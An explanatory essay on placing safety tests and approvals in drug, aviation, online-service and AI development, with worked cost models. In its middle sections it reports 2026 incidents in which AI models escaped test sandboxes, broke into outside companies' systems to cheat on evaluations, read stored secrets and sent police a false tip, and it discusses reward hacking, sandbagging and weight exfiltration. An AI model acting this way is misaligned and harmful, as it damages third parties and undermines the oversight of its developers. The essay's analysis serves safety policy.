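# When to require safety tests and approvals in young high-risk industries

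## What a safety gate is and where it can stand

A safety gate is a point that a product or project may not pass until a stated test, review or approval is complete. In the United States, a company may not give a new drug to volunteers until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a chance to read the animal data. An aircraft maker needs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its design and then its factory. Companies can also set their own gates. Google, for example, tries out changes on part of an online service before releasing them to everyone. Companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, at first placed their gates mainly before public release. In 2025 and 2026, some checks moved earlier, towards training and internal use.

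Safety gates have drawbacks. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on experts from eight fields, including civil aviation and nanoscience, who all described trade-offs between aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. Strict testing before release gives strong assurance but tends to be expensive and slow to adapt. So a gate can fail by coming after the harm or by delaying a useful product over a test that means very little.

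### Three choices

Anyone setting up a safety gate has to decide when it applies, what evidence the developer must provide, and who decides whether the developer may proceed. In human drug trials, the gate comes before the first dose. According to FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, the required evidence includes animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, the study plans, any earlier human data, and information about the investigators. A team of FDA specialists, including a medical officer, a statistician and a pharmacologist, has 30 days to review it.

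The same gatekeeper can require different evidence at different stages. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can stop a phase 1 drug trial if it puts people at unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application holds too little information to judge the risk. From phase 2 on, it can also stop a study whose design clearly cannot meet its own objectives. These rules fit what the phases are for. Phase 1 gives the drug to 20 to 100 people, mainly to learn what dose the body tolerates, while phase 3 gives it to 300 to 3,000 to learn whether it helps.

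Staged approval grants permission in steps, each allowing wider exposure than the last. According to the FDA, about 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25–30% of the remainder get past phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three. Many of the rest fail because they show too little benefit, not because they hurt anyone, but the low success rate is still a reason not to read too much into an early pass.

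### Binding gates and weaker duties

A gate is binding when failure or missing evidence stops the project. The FDA does this with a clinical hold, an order to delay a proposed study or suspend a running one. Nobody may receive the drug in a proposed study that is on hold. When a running study is suspended, no new patients may start the drug, and those already taking it should stop unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue.

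Several other duties resemble gates but work differently. In a notification, the developer tells an authority that something has happened or is about to happen. For example, a drug trial sponsor must notify the FDA of a serious and unexpected suspected reaction within 15 calendar days of deciding that it is reportable. A report is a fuller account, often made on a schedule. Each year the sponsor tells the FDA about the trial's deaths, dropouts and most serious side effects, and the trial continues while the FDA reads the report. A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before a product may be used for a given purpose. The 30-day waiting period before a drug trial also contains a binding gate, because the FDA can impose a hold before it ends.

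You can tell these duties apart by what happens if the authority does not respond. A sponsor may begin a trial if the FDA does not respond within 30 days. After a hold, the FDA again has 30 days to answer a sponsor who has sent a complete response. But according to the eCFR, the trial stays stopped until the FDA says otherwise, even if the agency misses that deadline.

These distinctions are less clear in practice than in the definitions. The FDA can propose to end an entire investigation if the sponsor fails to file an accurate annual report, so the filing is binding even though bad news in it stops nothing automatically. A binding gate may also rarely block anything. The FDA describes clinical holds as rare and says that it often sends comments instead, which the sponsor is free to ignore. Holds may be rare because the threat of one makes companies prepare properly, or because reviewers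 let too much through, and we can't determine which from the number of holds alone.

Weaker duties are sometimes deliberate. Microsoft's experts described tests in cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where the thing under test interacts with a changing environment, as perhaps meant mainly to inform and only secondarily to enforce. Some of the new AI rules also rely on reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes contents for the private periodic reports required under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such reports inform officials, who would need a further power to stop a model.

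### How an AI model comes into use

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce these weights, which nobody writes by hand. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been adapted to a particular use.

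Later training, called post-training, adapts the model to a use. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, then build a product around the model. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Some systems include a filter that blocks harmful requests, so the finished product can produce different test results from the bare model.

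*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) defines internal deployment as a developer making a model available for use within its own organisation. Staff might use it for legal work, or to help design and train the next model. External deployment gives access to customers or the public. The company can shut off access through a website or programming interface, but it cannot recall the model's weights once people have downloaded them.

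Some models are never released outside the company, and others are available inside it before release. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available within OpenAI for six months before its public release. Training and internal use can also overlap. Anthropic let its staff use several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training and widened access over time. Anyone who wants a gate between training and internal use therefore has to specify which version it applies to.

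### The stages side by side

Aviation places its gates unusually early. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) lists seven phases, in which the agency sets the rules a design must meet and reviews the maker's plan for proving compliance before it turns to the factory and the test aircraft. The eCFR allows a prototype to fly on an experimental certificate for research and for showing compliance. The official flight tests come later, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires the applicant to show beforehand that the structure complies, the ground tests are complete and the aircraft matches its design, and to send the FAA its own flight test report.

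Online services are close to the opposite case. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as putting a change live in part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* reports up to 70 launches in some weeks, where a launch is any new code that makes a visible change to an application. A 30-day outside review of each launch would end that way of working.

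| Stage | Drug | Aircraft | Online service | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Laboratory discovery, before any application to the FDA | FAA fixes the rules and reviews the plan for proving compliance | Company decides | Developer chooses data and methods; there is no model to test yet |
| First build or training | Laboratory and animal tests, then an application to the FDA | FAA inspects the prototype against the design | Company tests the new code | Pretraining, then rounds of post-training and testing by the developer |
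| Limited trial or internal deployment | Human trials in three phases; FDA can impose a hold | Official flight tests, once the FAA authorises them | Change goes live in part of the service; company can reverse it | Staff use the model, sometimes before training ends |
| Release | FDA approves or refuses sale | FAA certifies the design and the factory | Change goes live for everyone | Customers or the public get access |
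| Continued use | FDA monitors safety; further studies with several thousand people | Maker must keep building to the approved design | Company watches the service and keeps changing it | Developer gathers feedback and updates the system |

The middle row groups drug trials with internal deployment of AI models, though they serve different purposes. Sponsors run drug trials to produce evidence, and they must give the FDA their plans and results before and during testing. Companies deploy AI models internally mostly to get work done, and any evidence about safety is a by-product. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) draws the same contrast with drugs and argues that governments and the public lack basic visibility into internal AI use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, found that governance of internal deployment was apparently absent. The reporting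 duties in California, New York and the EU fill part of that gap.

### What makes an industry young

For the purpose of placing gates, an industry is young when it has had few accidents to learn from, its designs change quickly, and nobody has compared its test results with real outcomes. Its age in years matters less. An established industry can have a young product, which is one reason the FAA writes special conditions for individual designs.

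People learn what to measure from accidents. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cars. The industry first treated crashes as drivers' errors and responded with lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. Crashes kept rising, and attention turned to seatbelts and the "crashworthiness" of the vehicle. European rules later widened that idea to cover pedestrians and cyclists. A young industry has little of this history, and a clean record may only mean that few people have used the product. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but the case for risks from future capabilities still relies on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

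Tests become outdated quickly when technology changes fast. Weidinger and colleagues describe AI researchers creating benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that they expect to lose much of their value within months. But testing can still work when a product changes quickly. Google changes its services constantly, and uses canary releases to see how a change behaves in real use before releasing it more widely.

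The lack of comparison between tests and outcomes is probably the most serious of the three. Medicine does make this comparison. Reports to a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. An FDA database on medical devices showed failures that differed by patients' race, which led officials to issue guidance on whom device trials should include. AI developers have begun to do something similar with data from real conversations, but from a low base. By December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

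The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do better in tests before release than in practice. That finding is mostly about usefulness. For safety, a test that overstates what a model can do may make a gate too strict, while one that leaves out the users may make it too lax. Nobody can say how valid either test is, meaning how well its results predict harm, without outcomes to check them against.

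### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology is easy to change early on, but too little is known then about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (p. 19, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

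His example was the car. In 1908 changing its design would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, too much else depended on the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes this difficulty to growing interdependence, since changing one developed technology means changing many others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains the early ignorance by pointing out that effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. If so, no test before use can supply all the missing knowledge. The AI safety report calls the same bind the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, but waiting leaves people exposed.

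Collingridge gave up on better prediction and instead advised making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. A canary release is a nearly pure example. Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that early on nobody can say how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908 no one could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. Without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, a developer can do little with the advice to stay flexible.

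Croy also thinks the choice is less stark than Collingridge suggested, since most technologies allow some prediction. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. This seems right, and it is why the placement of gates is worth arguing about. A limited trial lets people learn about a product while few face the risk and before much else depends on it. It helps less with harms that appear only at large scale, and it is poorly suited to cases where a single failure would be irreversible.

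Microsoft's experts agreed that early choices in the design of a testing regime are hard to scale down or undo later. This is a problem for an industry that does not yet know which tests predict harm.

This suggests an order for the decisions. The first step is to find the earliest stage at which the product could hurt someone, because a later gate would miss some of the harm. The second is to compare a gate there with a later one, which may allow better tests but may also leave more people exposed before it. The third is to choose which tests can block the product and which only inform the decision. Permission can then come all at once, in steps, or through many small checks, and in a new field some of the rules should probably be provisional from the start. An AI developer has to make the same choices for training and internal use as well as for release, and the law already fixes some of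 the dates. Where no test has proved reliable enough to block a product, a waiting period or a fixed reporting date may work better. The last step is to decide in advance what would show that the gate has stopped working and who has the authority to move it.

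## Finding the first stage at which harm can occur

Regulators can find the earliest point at which a product could hurt someone by listing every stage of its life, including those that nobody outside the company sees. For each stage, they can ask who could get hurt and whether stopping there would end the danger. The second question is easy to forget. If a company halts a drug trial, nobody takes another dose, but closing a laboratory that has lost a vial of a dangerous virus does not bring the vial back. A required safety test or approval does the most good just before a stage where stopping would not end the danger.

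### METR's argument about AI

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, January 2025) criticises the early focus on tests before public release, including in METR's own earlier work. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, and toy makers check for parts that a child could choke on, because the main danger is to the customer. Testing an AI model just before release would likewise make sense if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use.

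METR thinks a powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, even before its developer releases it. Someone could steal the weights and do harm with them. Employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR says the model could do this as early as training.

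A test run after staff have started using a model cannot prevent harm from that use, and testing does little to prevent theft of a model's weights at any stage. At a minimum, METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asks them to secure the weights they already have before developing stronger models, and not to build a model they do not expect to be able to handle safely.

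The point about timing is hard to dispute, but the premise that models can do this sort of damage is doubtful. In January 2025, METR cited no case in which a model had done it.

METR also argues that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. If a company takes a model off its online service or tells its staff to stop using it, the risks from that use end. If it stops training, the weights it has already produced are still on its computers, where someone could steal them even if nobody is using the model. Deployment is also irreversible when a company publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them. A company could delete weights it had decided were too dangerous to keep, but it would lose something very expensive, and deletion would not help if a thief already had a copy.

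METR says tests before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks, and are probably necessary for responsible development. But it thinks they are not enough, so it proposes keeping them and adding other checkpoints.

### Rules before sale in other industries

METR briefly mentions that society demands strict security for pathogens and nuclear technology long before anyone deploys them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes this kind of comparison in detail, reviewing the pre-sale rules for dangerous pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, pesticides, drugs, medical devices, experimental aircraft and test reactors. It then concentrates on US rules for pathogens and toxins, new chemicals, and pesticides.

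Pathogens require approval at the earliest stage, before a laboratory may possess them. Nobody may possess the Ebola virus, for any purpose, without a certificate of registration from the US Department of Health and Human Services. To get one, a laboratory must submit security, biosafety and incident response plans, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. These requirements apply whether or not the laboratory has a product to sell.

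The rules for new chemicals tighten as more people come into contact with the substance. A manufacturer doing research on small quantities must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may be exposed, including its own staff. It can base the assessment largely on information it already has. To try the chemical on a limited market, it must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum quantity it will make and the maximum number of people who could be exposed. Pesticide makers need an experimental permit from the EPA before they can test an unregistered product, and must submit the results of any appropriate earlier tests for toxicity and environmental harm.

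Stix and colleagues chose these three because they expect accidents with advanced AI to have similar features: high impact, wide reach, high speed and damage that is hard to repair. They left experimental aircraft and test reactors to an appendix. This seems reasonable for aircraft at least, because a prototype's crash may kill people on board and on the ground but does not spread from city to city.

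The study kept only cases in which officials already had oversight before sale, so it can show that such rules are workable, but not how common they are or whether industries without them do worse. The comparison between viruses and AI models is also imperfect. The government publishes a list of the pathogens that need a certificate, so a laboratory knows whether it needs one before the sample arrives, but an AI developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it.

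### Harm before release in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, METR's argument could rest on real incidents. The most serious one happened during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with certain safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. The test was supposed to take place in an environment cut off from the internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to cheat by stealing the test answers, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

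Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's account and an account at a third, unnamed service. In OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the cloud infrastructure.

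There were signs of trouble before the July test. In May, a team at OpenAI had seen models going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that during one training run, models had increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and had sometimes received rewards after doing so. In Sabin's account, then, the harm to outsiders occurred during testing, but some of the behaviour behind it appeared during training.

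Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, who know that they are in one, Hugging Face had no warning.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. In the worst case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed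 the break-ins.

One of the three models involved was a research prototype that Anthropic did not plan to release generally. A requirement to pass safety tests before public release would never have applied to it, however strict the tests were.

The first search missed a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an unfinished Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into an outside system in January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is some reassurance about how often this happens, although Anthropic found these cases only by deliberately searching for them.

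Outside testers can cause harm as well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. This rate is not really comparable with Anthropic's much lower six in 141,006, because AISI was running one model with an open connection, while Anthropic's total covered every run in which a model might have got online.

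The October cases were milder and came from a wider range of work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on a server they should have left alone, submitted a sensitive form and obtained data that a website had restricted. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal.

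In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, says that the model had been told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

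This happened in July 2026, months after Haiku 4.5 was released. Willison had quoted from its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, in October 2025. The stages therefore overlap. A company keeps using a model internally after release, sometimes for tasks that no customer would give it, and the list of stages has to include that use.

### How well METR's argument holds up

These incidents confirm METR's central claim that a model can harm outsiders before its release. METR's argument also includes model theft and deliberate misuse by employees. Those risks may still be serious, but these incidents aren't evidence for them because neither happened in these cases.

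The cases come closest to METR's worry about models acting against their developers' intentions, but they fit it only loosely. METR was concerned about models with unwanted goals of their own. Anthropic saw no evidence of such goals in its July review, and OpenAI says its models were trying to solve the problems it had set them. They used methods that nobody had approved. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it affects the choice of test, because a search for hidden goals could miss a model that has no such goals but is too determined to finish its assignment.

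METR's minimum proposal was to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, but the worst incidents happened during this kind of test. A capability test needs a model with its safeguards off and a realistic target to attack, which makes testing one of the more dangerous stages a model goes through. It should be listed as a separate stage, with a required check before it begins.

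How much all this matters depends partly on whether small incidents are a sign of larger ones to come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of models, behaving equally badly, could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. That is a forecast, and Amodei was arguing for slower development across the industry when he made it. The incidents themselves support the narrower claim that harm to outsiders can begin in testing. This is enough to show that the list should start with testing, but not how strict the gate at that stage should be.

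### The list for one model

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because Anthropic used it heavily without releasing it to the general public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated April 7, assesses the model's risks. Staff used it for coding, generating data and other work in which it acted with some independence, and certain customers had access through a limited preview. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous goals, but had seen that it was willing to act against its developer's intentions to complete a task.

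Mythos Preview was also good at hacking, so a thief would have had good reason to want it. It solved 157 of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, a test set based on real security flaws. That was more than any other model in the results Willison quotes.

The entries below are judgements about what could happen at each stage. They do not mean that Mythos Preview caused any of these harms.

| Stage | Who could get hurt | Would stopping here end the danger? |
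|---|---|---|
| Planning | Nobody, since there is no model | Yes |
| Training | Owners of any system the model can reach; victims of anyone who steals the weights | No, because the weights remain |
| Testing of hacking ability | Anthropic, its testing partners, and strangers if the test environment leaks | It prevents new break-ins but does not recover copied data |
| Internal use | Anthropic, and outsiders whose systems the model can reach | Only partly, because its code and data stay in use |
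| Limited preview | The chosen customers and anyone they might target | Mostly, since Anthropic can shut off access |
| General release (had not happened by April 2026) | The public, including people who never use the model | Mostly, unless Anthropic publishes the weights |

The entry for internal use is less optimistic than METR's claim that the risks from internal use stop when the use stops. Stopping use prevents new misbehavior by the model, but it does less to reduce the risks from code the model has already written or data that has already gone into another project. For example, Anthropic considers the danger of a model altering the results of safety research. A false result could keep misleading people long after the company switched the model off.

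Someone could first get hurt during training, so the earliest gate should come before it. There is no model to test at that point, but companies can provide other evidence. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks "before and during training", as appropriate. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before training they could disclose information such as the expected computing power, a description of the data, the security measures, and a forecast of the model's capabilities. Companies should already have this information. Officials can also check parts of it against each other, because the amount of computing power and data gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be. For example, they would have reason to question a company that planned an enormous training run but forecast a modest model.

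Belfield accepts that forecasts can be wrong and that companies also need to watch for surprises during training. A gate based only on a forecast could therefore let through a model that turns out much more capable than expected. Security is easier to judge in advance because an inspector can examine how a company protects its computers before they hold any model weights.

The gate before a hacking test can use similar evidence. In the cases from Anthropic's July review, the machines had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Those checks would not have required knowing how capable the model was.

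## Comparing an early gate with a late one: a worked calculation

An early gate can prevent harm that a later one would be too late to stop. But early tests tend to be weaker, because there is less of the product to examine and nobody has seen it in use. A small calculation can show when the earlier date is worth the weaker test. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### The cost of each gate

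Suppose a product may have one serious fault, and its developer can test it once, either early or late. If the test indicates a fault, the developer looks for it and either repairs it or finds nothing wrong, in which case the delay was needless.

| Symbol | Meaning | Early gate | Late gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of a serious fault | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| q | Chance that the test catches the fault | 0.4 | 0.8 |
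| a | Chance of a false alarm on a sound product | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| H | Total harm if the test misses the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| F | Cost of repair | 5 | 20 |
| D | Cost of a needless delay | 20 | 20 |
| C | Cost of testing | 1 | 2 |
| E | Harm from the fault between the early and the late gate | None if caught | Unknown |

The expected cost of the early gate is:

p[(1 − q)H + qF] + (1 − p)aD + C

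The square brackets cover faulty products. Either the test misses the fault and the full harm follows, or it catches the fault and the developer pays for a repair. The next term covers false alarms on sound products. The developer pays for the test in every case. The formula for the late gate is the same except that it replaces qF with q(F + E), because some of the harm has already happened by the time the test catches a fault.

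The early gate costs 34.9 in total (30 for missed faults, 0.1 for repairs, 3.8 for false alarms and 1 for the test). The late gate costs 13.75 (10 for missed faults, 0.8 for repairs, 0.95 for false alarms and 2 for the test), plus 0.04 for every unit of E. Having no gate would cost 50. The two gates cost the same when E is about 529, so the late gate costs less unless more than half of the harm happens before it.

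When H is much larger than the other costs, the late gate is better unless the share of harm that comes before it exceeds 1 − (early q / late q), which here is 1 − 0.4/0.8, or one half. This rule is useful because p and H, probably the hardest numbers to estimate, mostly cancel out. But if only one product in a hundred had a serious fault, the threshold would rise to about 729, because false alarms would matter more relative to real faults. Late repairs may also cost more than 20, but even a cost of 100 would only lower the threshold to about 449.

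The choice between an early gate and a late one depends heavily on when the harm happens. A side effect that builds up over years of public use does little damage before release, which favours waiting for the better test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during testing. A gate at release would come after nearly all of the harm from a fault like that, so even a poor early test is worth having.

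### When the early test improves

If the early test improves to catch 70% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate, the cost of the early gate falls to about 18.1 and the threshold to about 108. Most of the drop in the threshold comes from catching more faults, which alone would lower it to 156, while fewer false alarms alone would lower it only to 481. So as an industry learns how to test, the best place for its gate moves earlier.

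OpenAI has tried to improve an early test in roughly this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They compared these counts with the newer model's behaviour after release. Where the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. An older test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, covered only types of disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those types, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

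The simulation predicted exact rates less reliably. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of cheating on a task, but the real rate was 35.2. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, it was no more accurate on average than assuming no change from the previous model. It did better on the types that had changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

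### Estimating q from a few cases

The calculation treats q as known, but a young industry has to estimate it from a handful of cases. Suppose four products had serious faults and the early test caught three. A standard method starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then updates it on the cases. After S catches in N faults, the result is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, which are 4 and 2 here. The mean is 4/6, or 0.67, and the 95% range is roughly 0.28 to 0.95.

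That range is too wide to settle where the gate should go. If q is 0.28, the late gate is better unless E exceeds about 678. If q is 0.95, the early gate is better even if no harm occurs between the two. Because the expected cost is linear in q, someone who has to choose now can still use the mean of q, which puts the threshold for E at about 197, but they should expect to change their mind.

Learning more takes a long time. If the test caught 30 of 40 faults, the range would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.86. But if one product in 20 has a serious fault, it takes about 80 products to encounter four faults and 800 to encounter 40. An industry that redesigns its product every few months will not have 800 comparable ones. Old results may not carry over to new AI models anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse in tests than in other settings,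 a pattern called sandbagging. A test that worked on one model could therefore miss the same ability in the next.

The usual textbook formula for a 95% range works badly here because it assumes a large sample. For three catches out of four, it gives a range from 0.33 to 1.17, even though a catch rate can't exceed 1. For four out of four, it gives exactly 1, with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either the Bayesian method above or the Wilson interval. The choice of method also matters for slightly larger samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals from 15 yes-or-no results contained the true value 96% of the time, while bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the same results repeatedly, did so only 69% of the time.

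Drug developers have much more data, and their estimates still vary. *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials* (Monticello, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared animal studies of 182 molecules with the first human trials, organ system by organ system. The animal studies had flagged 48% of the problems that appeared in people, with a false-alarm rate of 16%, which is quite close to the illustrative early test. When the animals showed no problem, people showed none 86% of the time. In *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020), the corresponding figure for 108 cancer drugs was only 50%. Differences in how common side effects are in each group may explain part of the gap, since they affect how far a clean result can be trusted. Whatever the cause, an estimate from one group of products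 may be a poor guide to another.

### What happens to the blocked products

Even a long record may not reveal q. If 100 products behave exactly as predicted for the early gate, the test blocks 21, of which two have a serious fault and 19 are sound. The other 79 go into use, and three cause serious harm.

If the blocked products never go into use, the record contains only 21 blocked products, 79 released ones and three disasters. That record is consistent with all 21 having been dangerous, in which case the test caught 21 of 24 dangerous products without a false alarm, and with all 21 having been safe, in which case it caught none.

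Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a court never learns whether a defendant would have come back if the judge keeps them in jail. Drug research has the same gap. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) points out that compounds dropped before human trials are missing from the studies of how well animal tests work, and that their effects on people "remain unknown". Several of these authors belong to groups that oppose animal experiments, but Liu and Fan, who work at Johnson & Johnson, raise a related concern. They say in *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026) that many earlier studies concentrated on approved drugs, whose side effects tend to be milder or easier to manage. The 48% figure has a similar weakness, since all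 182 molecules had reached human trials. OpenAI, too, can check its simulation only against models it releases.

The missing evidence probably makes gatekeepers too strict. If an official approves a product that hurts people, the public will probably hear about it, but hardly anyone will notice a safe product that never appeared. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) finds, in a theoretical model, that a regulator who expects to be judged this way limits or delays approval even when no new information is on the way. The calculation above may also understate the harm from a false alarm. It counts a delay as a loss of 20, but if the developer gives up on a sound product, users lose all its benefits.

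Disagreement between gatekeepers can supply some of the missing evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for bail, lending and hiring, where different people make different decisions about similar cases. If one country blocks a product and another allows it, the second country's experience helps show whether the alarm was false, provided that people use the product similarly in both. A developer can also plant known faults to see whether the test finds them, or run a new test for a while without using it to block anything. The trial run gives the most direct evidence on both q and a, but people may get hurt if the developer ignores a correct alarm.

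### Gans's case for learning through use

When harms appear only once people use a product, delaying its release reveals very little about them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), models this situation. A planner decides how widely society should adopt an AI system in the first of two periods. If the system is harmful, the chance of finding out in that period equals the share of society that adopts it. Full adoption therefore reveals for certain whether the system is harmful, and the planner can withdraw a harmful one before the second period. This amounts to a late gate, with use as the test.

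Gans works in symbols, but invented numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that a harmful system does damage of 10, and that there is a 15% chance of harm. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. The expected damage is 1.5, so adopting at once loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But there is an 85% chance that the system turns out safe, which adds an expected 0.765 in the second period. The total is a gain of 0.265, so adopting at once is worthwhile despite the expected first-period loss, because it reveals whether the system is safe.

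In general, with benefit b, damage d and a weight δ on the second period, full adoption pays when the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). That is about 17% here, compared with 10% for a planner who cannot learn anything. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its own payoff formula.)

The answer changes if nobody can withdraw the system. The second period then has an expected loss too, full adoption loses 0.95, and the best choice is not to adopt at all. If the chance of harm were 10%, the best choice would be for half of society to adopt.

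Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. Gans attributes the difference to their assumption that society learns about the risks over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". If lab learning works, people don't need to be exposed to the technology for society to learn about its risks. Whether this assumption holds depends on the harm. Laboratories already screen drugs, for example, but a short study of a social media algorithm may miss how it changes people's behaviour over time.

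### Harm that outlasts withdrawal

The ability to switch a system off supports early adoption only if the harm stops when the use stops. If, in the same example, the planner can withdraw the system but the damage continues, early adoption loses about 1.1. That is worse than being unable to withdraw it, because society gives up the benefits and still suffers the damage. Copied data and an escaped virus both cause harm that continues after the system is withdrawn.

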